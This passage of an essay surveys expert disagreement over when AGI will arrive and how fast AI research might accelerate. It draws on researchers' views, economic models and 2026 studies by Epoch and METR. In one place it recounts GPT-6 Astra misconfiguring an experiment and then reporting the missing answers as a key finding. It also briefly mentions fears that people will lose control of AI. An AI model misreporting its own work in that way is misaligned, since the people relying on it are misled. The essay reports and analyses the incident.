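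Patel replied that imitation and experience work well together. A model that has read a great deal of mathematics solves hard problems often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. Without that knowledge, it would almost never solve one by accident, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Companies now train their best models this way, which addresses Sutton's complaint that models never find out whether they were right, at least where a computer can check the result.

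It doesn't answer the complaint that models stop learning after release. Companies can let a model keep notes and can train a new version every few months, but GPT-6 Astra still discards the notation it invents for one puzzle before it starts the next. If notes and frequent retraining prove good enough for most jobs, AGI may not require the kind of learning Sutton advocates, even if he is right about how minds ought to learn.

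### Chollet: skill is not the same as learning efficiently

François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, argued in a 2019 paper that researchers were measuring skill at particular tasks instead of intelligence. With enough training data, a developer can train a system to acquire almost any skill, so a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

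Chollet's first ARC benchmark consists of small puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet expected language models to fail at such puzzles however large they became, and for several years they did. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

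Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough but denied that the model was AGI. The ARC Prize team soon published a harder set of puzzles, on which o3 scored only a few per cent. Models have since improved on that set too, and Astra has done well on the third benchmark.

Chollet can say that o3 supports his argument, because OpenAI had to add a new method and not just make the model bigger. But OpenAI added it to a language model, and within five years of GPT-3. If new methods are this easy to add, the need for them is a weak reason to expect a long wait. His remaining argument is mostly about efficiency, since o3 used 172 times as much computing to get a few more puzzles right, and a child would not need that much more effort.

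Chollet's preferred remedy is program synthesis, in which a neural network guides a search for a short program that reproduces the examples. He also thinks the fashion for language models has wasted time, and says OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

### Marcus: unreliable generalisation

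Gary Marcus has made roughly the same objection to neural networks since the 1990s. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he describes a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only examples that ended in the same digit. The networks could repeat new numbers that ended in that digit but failed on numbers that ended in the other one, although a person would see at once that the rule was to copy the input.

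Marcus concluded that neural networks generalise well to cases that resemble the examples they have seen and fail on cases that don't. He thinks bigger networks handle a wider range of cases but have the same weakness. He therefore predicts that language models will keep making strange mistakes in unfamiliar situations until developers combine them with symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to any input.

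The 1998 result doesn't carry over directly to today's models. In those small networks, each output digit had its own connections, and the connections for the last digit had been trained on only one answer. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position in a text, so it can copy a word to a place where that word never appeared in training. Experiments on current models are needed to find out whether it fails in less obvious ways. A model has now solved a Millennium Prize problem whose solution was not in any training data, so if models work only within the range of their training data, that range must at least be very large.

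Marcus replies that most recent progress has come from the "harness", the software around the model, which includes loops, conditional rules and tools for running code. He considers these symbolic AI, so he thinks the companies have quietly taken his advice. He may be right, but if so, his argument no longer gives much reason to think that AGI is far off, because companies are already building the hybrid systems he recommended.

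### Mitchell: tests that do not measure understanding

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, focuses on how people interpret test results. People who pass the bar exam can usually also advise a client, but nobody has shown that the same is true of language models. A model that passes may have seen similar questions in training, or it may use a shortcut that the examiners never considered.

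Mitchell changes tests in ways that shouldn't trouble anyone who understands them. She and her colleague Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?", then repeated the puzzles with the alphabet in an invented order. People did nearly as well as before, while the models did much worse. If the models succeed by relying on familiar patterns, they should do worse on the altered puzzles, and their high benchmark scores should keep failing to turn into dependable work.

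Taylor Webb and colleagues objected that the altered puzzles also required the models to count positions in a strange alphabet, which language models did badly at the time. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. This answers that experiment well, but the general problem remains because each new benchmark needs the same scrutiny.

AGI may also not require understanding in Mitchell's sense, since most definitions concern what a system can do. If an AI ran a company's accounts correctly for years, few customers would care whether it used concepts or shortcuts. Mitchell would probably reply that shortcuts fail when circumstances change, which happens often in accounting. So her argument is a reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks, but it does not by itself imply that AGI is far off.

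### Brooks: the physical world is harder than it looks

Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, agrees with LeCun that the physical world is the hard part, but his reasons come from building machines. He wrote in September 2025 that the humanoid robots then in development would not learn dexterity by watching videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't capture what they sense. Engineers had collected images and speech for decades before deep learning made good use of them, but they have no comparable history of collecting touch data.

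Brooks therefore expects many impressive demonstrations and few useful household robots. Marcus made the same forecast for 2026 and noted that Brooks had been saying for years how hard it would be to get robots to work in people's homes.

Robot companies can reply that they are adding touch sensors and that robots can practise in simulation, where mistakes do no damage. How much Brooks's argument should push back forecasts of AGI depends mostly on whether the definition includes physical work, as the definition of HLMI does. One safety leader allowed one to three extra years for robots, but Brooks's experience suggests that is too few. Cars with experimental autopilots have existed since the 1980s, and nobody can yet buy one that drives itself everywhere.

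### Who has moved, and who gives no date

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Marcus each propose something different to replace language models or add to them. They can't all have identified the one essential method, although AGI might combine several of their ideas. Their criticisms of language models are more convincing than their proposed remedies, which have received less funding and produced fewer results.

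As with Bengio in 2023, doubts about current methods don't determine when a researcher expects AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026, LeCun said "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who also thinks important pieces are missing, expected AGI in five to ten years.

| Researcher | Earlier statement | Later statement | Change |
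|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | At least a decade, probably much more (March 2024) | Never through language models; no date for other methods (January 2026) | Little |
| Sutton | 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040 (2010s) | 25% by 2030 (2024) | None |
| Chollet | About ten years | About five years (2025) | Earlier |
| Marcus | Not by 2029 (2022) | Not in 2026 or 2027 (December 2025) | None |
| Mitchell | No date | No date | – |
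| Brooks | 2200 (2018) | Humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from video (September 2025) | None |
| Karpathy | "Really, really far away" (2012) | About a decade (October 2025) | Much earlier |

LeCun's figures are less precise than the table suggests. He gave the first in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann LeCun*). Seven months later he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. He told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would eventually match people in every domain. He said this needed "a few conceptual breakthroughs", but didn't guess how long they would take.

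Sutton's later figure is the chance that researchers will "understand intelligence" by 2030, which is not quite the same as building an AGI. He described 2030 as a target that researchers would probably miss. Chollet has changed his view the most of the six critics. In 2025 he forecast AGI in about five years, which puts him among those who expect it in the near term.

Marcus has been consistent, partly because he makes a limited claim. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and he later stood by that date. He also has a bet at 10:1 odds with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about AI's performance on ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027. Neither bet commits him to any view about 2035. Brooks gave his date of 2200 when the writer Martin Ford asked leading researchers by what year AGI would have an even chance of existing. Most of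 the others would answer only anonymously.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, is less of a critic than the other six. In 2012 he wrote a blog post about how far computers were from understanding a funny photograph. In October 2025 he told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, in an interview titled *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*. Agents then could not keep learning and were bad at using computers. He thought these problems were solvable but would take work. He described his estimate as an intuition from about fifteen years in the field.

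Many sceptics welcomed the remark. Karpathy then wrote that his timeline was five to ten times longer than what people said at San Francisco parties, but that ten years should still count as very optimistic. The following February he said that coding agents had basically started working only in December. Programming is only one kind of work, so this does not refute his ten-year estimate, but one of the problems shrank much faster than his interview had suggested.

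### Toner's argument that "long" now means ten or twenty years

Helen Toner made a similar point six months before Karpathy, in *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025). Before ChatGPT, Toner recalls, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years and wanted to start preparing. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come within about thirty years, and preferred to work on present problems such as bias and surveillance. By 2025, many self-described sceptics were saying it was ten or twenty years away, a forecast that had seemed alarming a few years earlier.

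Toner thinks these researchers have not noticed how much their timeline concedes. Someone who says "relax, AGI is fifteen years away" is reassuring people with a timeline that alarmists used to give. Toner prefers the vaguer term "human-level AI" because she thinks definitions of AGI vary too much, but she argues that vagueness doesn't justify denying the overall trend.

One reader of the essay objected that long timelines had become short only among people Toner knows in technology circles. Two months earlier, when someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and one replied "not in our lifetimes".

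The objection is partly right, since the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were generally more cautious than the critics Toner had in mind. But the physicists were asked about their own jobs, and even AI researchers give later dates when asked that kind of question. The physicists also know much more about physics than about AI. Although their laughter is decent evidence that their work is harder than programmers imagine, it is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do in 2045. Even the surveyed AI researchers gave HLMI a substantial chance of arriving within twenty years, so Toner's claim holds well beyond San Francisco if it is read as a claim about serious possibility.

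A second suspicion is that experts always say "twenty years", which is close enough to attract funding but too far away for anyone to check soon. Simon gave that figure in 1965, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that predictions tend to cluster 15 to 25 years ahead.

In surveys of conference authors, the expected wait for HLMI shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, so researchers were not merely repeating the same number while the date receded by a year every year. Individual forecasts also differ in how easily one can check them. Marcus and Sutton named calendar years, which makes their forecasts easier to check than Karpathy's "a decade", a safer phrase for the forecaster. Karpathy will have kept to his forecast if he says "five years" in 2030, but if he says "a decade" again, his date will have receded, as in the kind of prediction that people make fun of.

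### What a twenty-year forecast concedes

If the median forecast for AGI is twenty years away, the chance of it arriving within ten depends on how many discoveries are missing. Suppose AGI needs a single breakthrough, which has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, with a median wait of twenty years. The chance of AGI within ten years is then 29%. If it needs two equally difficult breakthroughs, one after the other, with the same total median wait, the chance is about 21%. With four, it is about 11%. These assumptions are crude, but a researcher who believes in "a few" missing breakthroughs and a twenty-year median should find it hard to call near-term AGI absurd. To do that, she needs a much later date, as Brooks has, or a specific reason why AGI could not arrive in the first decade.

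In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, but his 80% range runs from three years away to a hundred. Ord thinks officials may hear such a range and plan for whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't.

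A forecaster who gives a figure of twenty years need not believe that AGI will probably come soon, that bigger language models will produce it, or that it will be dangerous. LeCun said in Seoul that recent security incidents with AI agents had exposed weak protections, which better engineering can fix. He also told Manyika that people will remain in charge of AI systems even when those systems are better at research.

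How long AGI takes to arrive also affects which preparations make sense. Toner wants governments to build technical expertise and researchers to get better at measuring and controlling AI, and much of that takes years. Ord points out that founding a research field or training doctoral students has little value if AI transforms the world in 2028. If that happens in 2046, four successive classes of doctoral students could finish before then.

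## Researchers who expect capable AI but slower change

Some researchers expect current methods to keep producing much more capable AI but doubt that it will soon do everyone's job or transform the economy. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that among people who aren't very worried about AI, many now expect AGI very soon but think its effects on the world will take a very long time.

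Cotra suggests a question that exposes this kind of disagreement, which can exist even between people who agree exactly on the date of AGI. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. How many years of progress, at the old human pace, will those fields make in each calendar year? Someone who answers "two" expects the time needed for furnaces, test flights and factories to limit progress, while someone who answers "fifty" expects AI to find ways around most of those delays.

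### Erdil's forecasts

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to keep advancing. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But when he spoke to Patel in November 2026, his median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's main doubt is about what he calls a software-only singularity, in which a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed stock of data, apart from data that AI generates. AI finds ways to use both far more efficiently, and each gain speeds up the search for the next. To produce something like ten years of progress in six months, this process would have to multiply efficiency many times over before the gains ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years.

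Patel rounds this to about 20% before 2029, which oddly implies that the yearly chance of full automation in Erdil's forecast falls after that date. If an intelligence explosion would quickly lead to full automation, and nothing else could achieve it by 2029, then the chance is about 10% a year until 2029 but only about 4% a year from then until 2040. If the two years before 2029 pass without an explosion, the chance of full automation by 2040 drops to 30 in 80, or about 38%, which would be a reason for Erdil to move his median later.

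So far the forecast has moved earlier. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gave Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, then 20 years away, and noted that Erdil's forecasts had shortened since 2023. The 2040 date is five years earlier. The real change may be larger, because Patel does not define "full automation", and if it includes physical work, it is harder to achieve than the full automation of remote work.

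*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate among researchers at Epoch AI, the group Ord says Erdil co-founded, about another reason to expect a long wait. One side argued that some of the missing abilities are harder to build than skill at mathematics or coding. Animals have been evolving to act sensibly in a changing world for hundreds of millions of years, while people have done algebra for only a few thousand, so an ability that feels effortless may be the more complex one. Matthew Barnett, on the other side, thought more computing power and better training might close the gaps fairly quickly. Evolutionary age alone is an unreliable guide to difficulty. Eyesight is ancient too, yet neural networks beat a trained person at a standard image-recognition test in 2015.

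### AI as a "normal" technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out a broader version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, although both transformed the world, so the essay is less dismissive of AI than its title sounds. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

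They have since made it clearer that they expect rapid technical progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to "continue improving quickly" and highly capable models to remain widely available. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously, and have founded a research organisation that will try to measure it, among other things. They expect the slowness to come after a capability exists, because they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in AI will.

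The "missing quadrant" is the part of a chart for people who take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Kapoor and colleagues hold this position and think too few others do. Company heads who predict a century of progress within a few years tend to take AI's power seriously but not the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same, and so concentrate on slowing the technology down. People who defend existing professions and institutions see the obstacles clearly but underrate the technology, or want to make it fit around what already exists.

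Their main example is medicine. If AI designed a thousand promising drugs in a month, doctors would still have to test each one on patients to see whether it works and is safe, which can take years. Unlike defenders of the status quo, Kapoor and colleagues ask which of these delays are necessary, whether computer simulations could replace some tests, and whether regulators could work differently.

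But if institutions can remove bottlenecks, the bottlenecks do not imply any particular speed of change. Kapoor and colleagues give no date for AGI or for the transformation they expect, so it would be inaccurate to cite them as holding a long timeline. A reader could accept their whole argument and still believe that AGI will exist in 2029.

They do doubt AI's capability in one important area, open-ended tasks. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these and on tasks with easily checked results. In their first trial of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

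Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct unless there is some future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. Both statements can be true if self-improvement invalidates the framework in some other way, or ends jobs only gradually. But the exception is large, because Kokotajlo and Christiano expect exactly this kind of discontinuity.

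### Why automating most of the work may not be enough

The bottleneck argument also applies inside an AI company. To build a better model, researchers choose an idea, write code to test it, wait while chips run the experiment and interpret the result. AI has made the coding much faster. Ord doubts that coding was ever the main constraint, because progress also depends on knowing which experiments are worth running and on inventing new designs.

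If AI takes over only the coding, the other steps in a project take as long as before. As coding gets faster, those steps make up a growing share of the project, until further improvements in coding save almost no time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same point in 1967 about computers with many processors, and engineers still use his formula. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people, the whole project goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

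A ten-week project might involve eight weeks of coding and two weeks of choosing ideas and waiting for experiments. If AI does the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI does the coding instantly, the project still takes two weeks, so automating that 80% of the work can make it at most five times as fast.

| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed if AI is instant |
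|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The ceiling rises steeply as the share of tasks that AI can do approaches 100%, and it doubles when the share goes from 80% to 90%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement. Greater efficiency yields more research output from the same chips on tasks that AI can already do, which brings a company closer to its present ceiling. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, which raises the ceiling.

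Amdahl's formula also assumes that people keep organising the work in the same way. When code becomes almost free, a research team can replace one large experiment with many small ones, or use the extra labour to run its chips more efficiently. Small experiments help less if the best ideas work only at large scale. Tom Davidson and James Tillman discuss this problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Their examples are the transformer and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network for each input. A thousand automated researchers running small experiments might test ideas like these, see no benefit and discard them.

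Progress can be very fast even with a tight bottleneck. If AGI were 14 years of research away at the old pace, a fivefold speed-up would bring it in less than three years. To justify a date like 2040, a sceptic has to argue that the maximum speed-up is less than fivefold, that it will take years to reach, or that AGI is much more than 14 years away at the old pace.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

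In an intelligence explosion, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A fivefold speed-up would not by itself be an explosion, and even complete automation of research does not guarantee one.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why with a model from economics. In the model, A is the efficiency of AI, and AI running on a fixed stock of chips does all the research. Doubling A then doubles the number of automated researchers. But twice as many researchers usually produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work. Economists represent this with an exponent λ of at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a second number, β, represents this effect. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β).

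The outcome depends on whether λ or β is larger. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%, so progress keeps accelerating. If the values are swapped, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%, and progress keeps slowing even though no step depends on a human.

Ramez Naam believes that diminishing returns currently outweigh the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises his reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research at OpenAI, each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last, and faster progress would require exponentially more chips and money.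 Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. That last point now looks doubtful, since METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic in November, but his argument about diminishing returns does not depend on it. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who studied the same question with an economic model, also concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find a much smaller gap. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in a combined benchmark score made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% and rising. Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to their model, but he finds a shortfall of five to ten times, while they find a shortfall of less than two times. The result therefore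 depends heavily on the data used in the model. Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop could still weaken if there is too little human judgement or good data, or too few chips for experiments, training or running the automated researchers.

Time is another limit. Ord recalls a thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, in which digital researchers work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

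If no cycle can take less than three months, because engineers have to build and test each new system, computers are 32 times as fast by the end of the fourth year instead of infinitely fast. After that, their speed grows 16-fold every year. A minimum cycle time thus prevents infinite speed but still allows growth far faster than any in the history of technology. Ord thinks it plausible that AI progress would climb to a faster steady rate, stay there for a while and then level off. The disruption would depend on how fast that steady rate is and how long it lasts.

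Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology". Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He wrote in his introduction to the essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way.

### From whether to how fast

Dan Williams names this position in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). He starts from what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which consists of three forecasts: AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

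People who hold what Williams calls "responsible AI scepticism" accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people can. But they expect self-improvement to be slower than enthusiasts do, and superintelligence to be more uneven, less powerful and more gradual in its effects. Williams leans towards this view himself and names Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker as examples of such sceptics.

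One of his general reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare. The superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years, so it needs very strong evidence. This is a fair starting point, but it applies more to the whole scenario than to its parts. A company automating its own research would be much less extraordinary than a transformation of the world economy, and researchers can directly observe how far that automation has progressed.

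Williams concedes that he knows of no knockdown argument against the superintelligence perspective. He concludes that responsible sceptics must accept that it may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

His account also makes the shift in opinion look more complete than it is. Williams excludes anyone who confidently predicts that deep learning is about to stall, so the people who remain are bound to argue mostly about speed. LeCun still denies that language models will lead to human-level AI. Even so, Erdil, Naam and Narayanan are among the best-known doubters of an intelligence explosion, and their doubts don't depend on AI having stopped improving.

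In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that AI self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) approvingly quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who expects people preparing for an explosion within a few years to prove "directionally correct". Lambert adds that San Francisco's competitive culture amplifies every worry about AI, and that the main risks debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. He thinks exaggerating the speed of change also does harm.

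Researchers who agree on where AI is heading can still disagree about how fast it will get there, and the speed matters. If AI takes over most office work in three years, millions of people will need new jobs before a government can pass and carry out a serious reform. If the change takes thirty years, many of those workers will have retired, and their children will have trained for other work.

### The reply from those who expect a feedback loop

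People who expect an explosion mostly accept Amdahl's arithmetic but expect AI to take over the remaining 20% of the work too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI gets better at research as well as faster, so choosing ideas is the next task for it to learn. Kokotajlo told Patel that once AI research is fully automated, many current weaknesses, such as models' need for enormous amounts of data, will "melt away relatively quickly".

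Patel answers the worry about judgement more specifically. To support his comparison of AI research with mathematics, he lists measures of progress that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also expects narrow advances in research to have broad effects. Engineers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it also worked for generating images.

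Cindy Wu objected that choosing a good measure is most of the work, because a model can learn to score well on a poor one without becoming more useful. Patel's examples would be fairly hard to cheat on, which partly answers her objection. But some of them are expensive, since comparing ten training methods by the relativity test would mean training ten models on old books. Better judgement would reduce the number of wasted experiments, but researchers would still have to pay for the necessary ones.

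On data, Patel cites his study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They found that better data explained more of the progress since 2019 in the first stage of language-model training than better network designs did. Most of the improvement came from methods for filtering text and generating artificial text, work that AI researchers do without expertise in any other subject. Davidson also thinks that a shortage of data would not stop an explosion. This reply is more convincing for text than for touch or the unwritten knowledge people pick up in a particular workplace.

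Slow adoption is a different kind of obstacle, because the feedback loop needs only one company to adopt AI for one purpose. A hospital that takes ten years to approve new software does not delay research at OpenAI. Superintelligence could therefore exist for years before most of the economy had changed. Ord compares such a system to a brilliant new graduate, who would still lack the experience, relationships and trust that senior jobs require. He thinks gaining them could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

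Such a delay would give workers time to adapt, but it does little to ease Kokotajlo's fear that people will lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. That loss of control could happen while most businesses are still deciding how to use AI.

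## The evidence on the points in dispute

Much of the disagreement about AGI is over three factual questions. When AI gets better at tasks with checkable results, does it also get better at tasks that need judgement? When AI helps with AI research, does each advance bring the next one sooner? And do current models lack some basic ability to learn? In the second half of 2026, researchers published experiments that bear on all three.

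### Proofs and office work

A company can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can mark the answers. This is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, which Newsroom America notes is true of choosing a new research direction. Patel and Kokotajlo expect AI to overcome this obstacle within a few years. If they are right, models that beat their predecessors at mathematics and coding should soon write better research plans too. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks a computer can mark and tasks it can't, so they would expect research plans to improve much more slowly than mathematical proofs.

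AI's mathematical proofs have improved very quickly. In November 2026, researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The same month, OpenAI finished a proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and cannot take fewer. This contradicted many researchers' expectation that the exponent would be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). A system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

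Finding such proofs takes some judgement. Proof-checking software can accept or reject a finished argument, but it cannot rank unfinished ideas by how worthwhile they are to pursue. The systems had to make those choices, and they made them well enough to solve problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Training on checkable results can therefore produce good judgement about intermediate steps that nobody checks. But the systems' finished proofs could always be checked, and the systems could try again whenever one failed. Researchers get no such signal from a badly planned project, or get it a year later.

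Researchers at Epoch AI looked for the same progress in their own jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks from five categories of the group's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Each task had a list of requirements that Epoch would also apply to a person's work, and output that met them all would be good enough for Epoch to automate the task. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the output on every task or sent it back for revision.

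One failure shows that the models did not suspect a faulty set-up as readily as a careful research assistant would. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the other models could do.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported another round with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and preferred their own output to better human work.

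A model can meet 82% of the requirements and still fail every task, because passing a task means meeting all of its requirements. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten only 14% of the time, and would need about 93% on each to have an even chance of passing. A rise of 11 points in the average could therefore make rare successes common. Real requirements are not equally hard, though, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easy ones first, so the last few points may take the longest.

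The way Epoch maintains its collection also partly explains why no model passed any task. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the group keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, a score of zero will be a poor measure of how much of the work AI has taken over.

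The two leading models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, yet they are 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Models' skill is uneven even across subjects where answers can be checked. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the first Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical version of the index but 164 on the software version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Anyone who forecasts AGI from benchmark scores needs to allow for this unevenness.

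Other tests of judgement have also gone badly for the models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark uses only the judgements they were highly confident in. Even then, the estimated agreement among people was only 77%. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Models also fell short of people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

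*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar point about whole projects with two case studies. The agents worked on unpublished research questions, so they could not have read the answers in training. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that better engineering alone is not enough, which fits the failures at Epoch.

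So far, gains on checkable tasks have carried over only in part to open-ended work. Models now do that work well enough to meet most of an employer's requirements, but a person still has to find and fix their mistakes. An AI company could run an experiment, which outsiders cannot, to settle whether the skills carry over. It would train a copy of a model further on only mathematics and code, then ask experienced researchers to grade research plans from the original and the copy without knowing which model wrote each. Clearly better plans from the copy would show that the skills had carried over. If its proofs improved but its plans did not, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks.

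### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

People who expect a feedback loop predict that AI will speed up AI research by a growing factor. Naam and other doubters predict that the speed-up will level off as ideas get harder to find and researchers wait for chips. Until the autumn of 2026, most of the public evidence was AI companies' own statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first detailed study by an outside group with access to a leading company's internal data.

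Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave the team free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

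METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded more broadly that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has doubled. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

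The figure depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the comparison understates its progress. A pace of 1.4 would be an unremarkable gain from better tools, while 2.9 would be close to an emergency.

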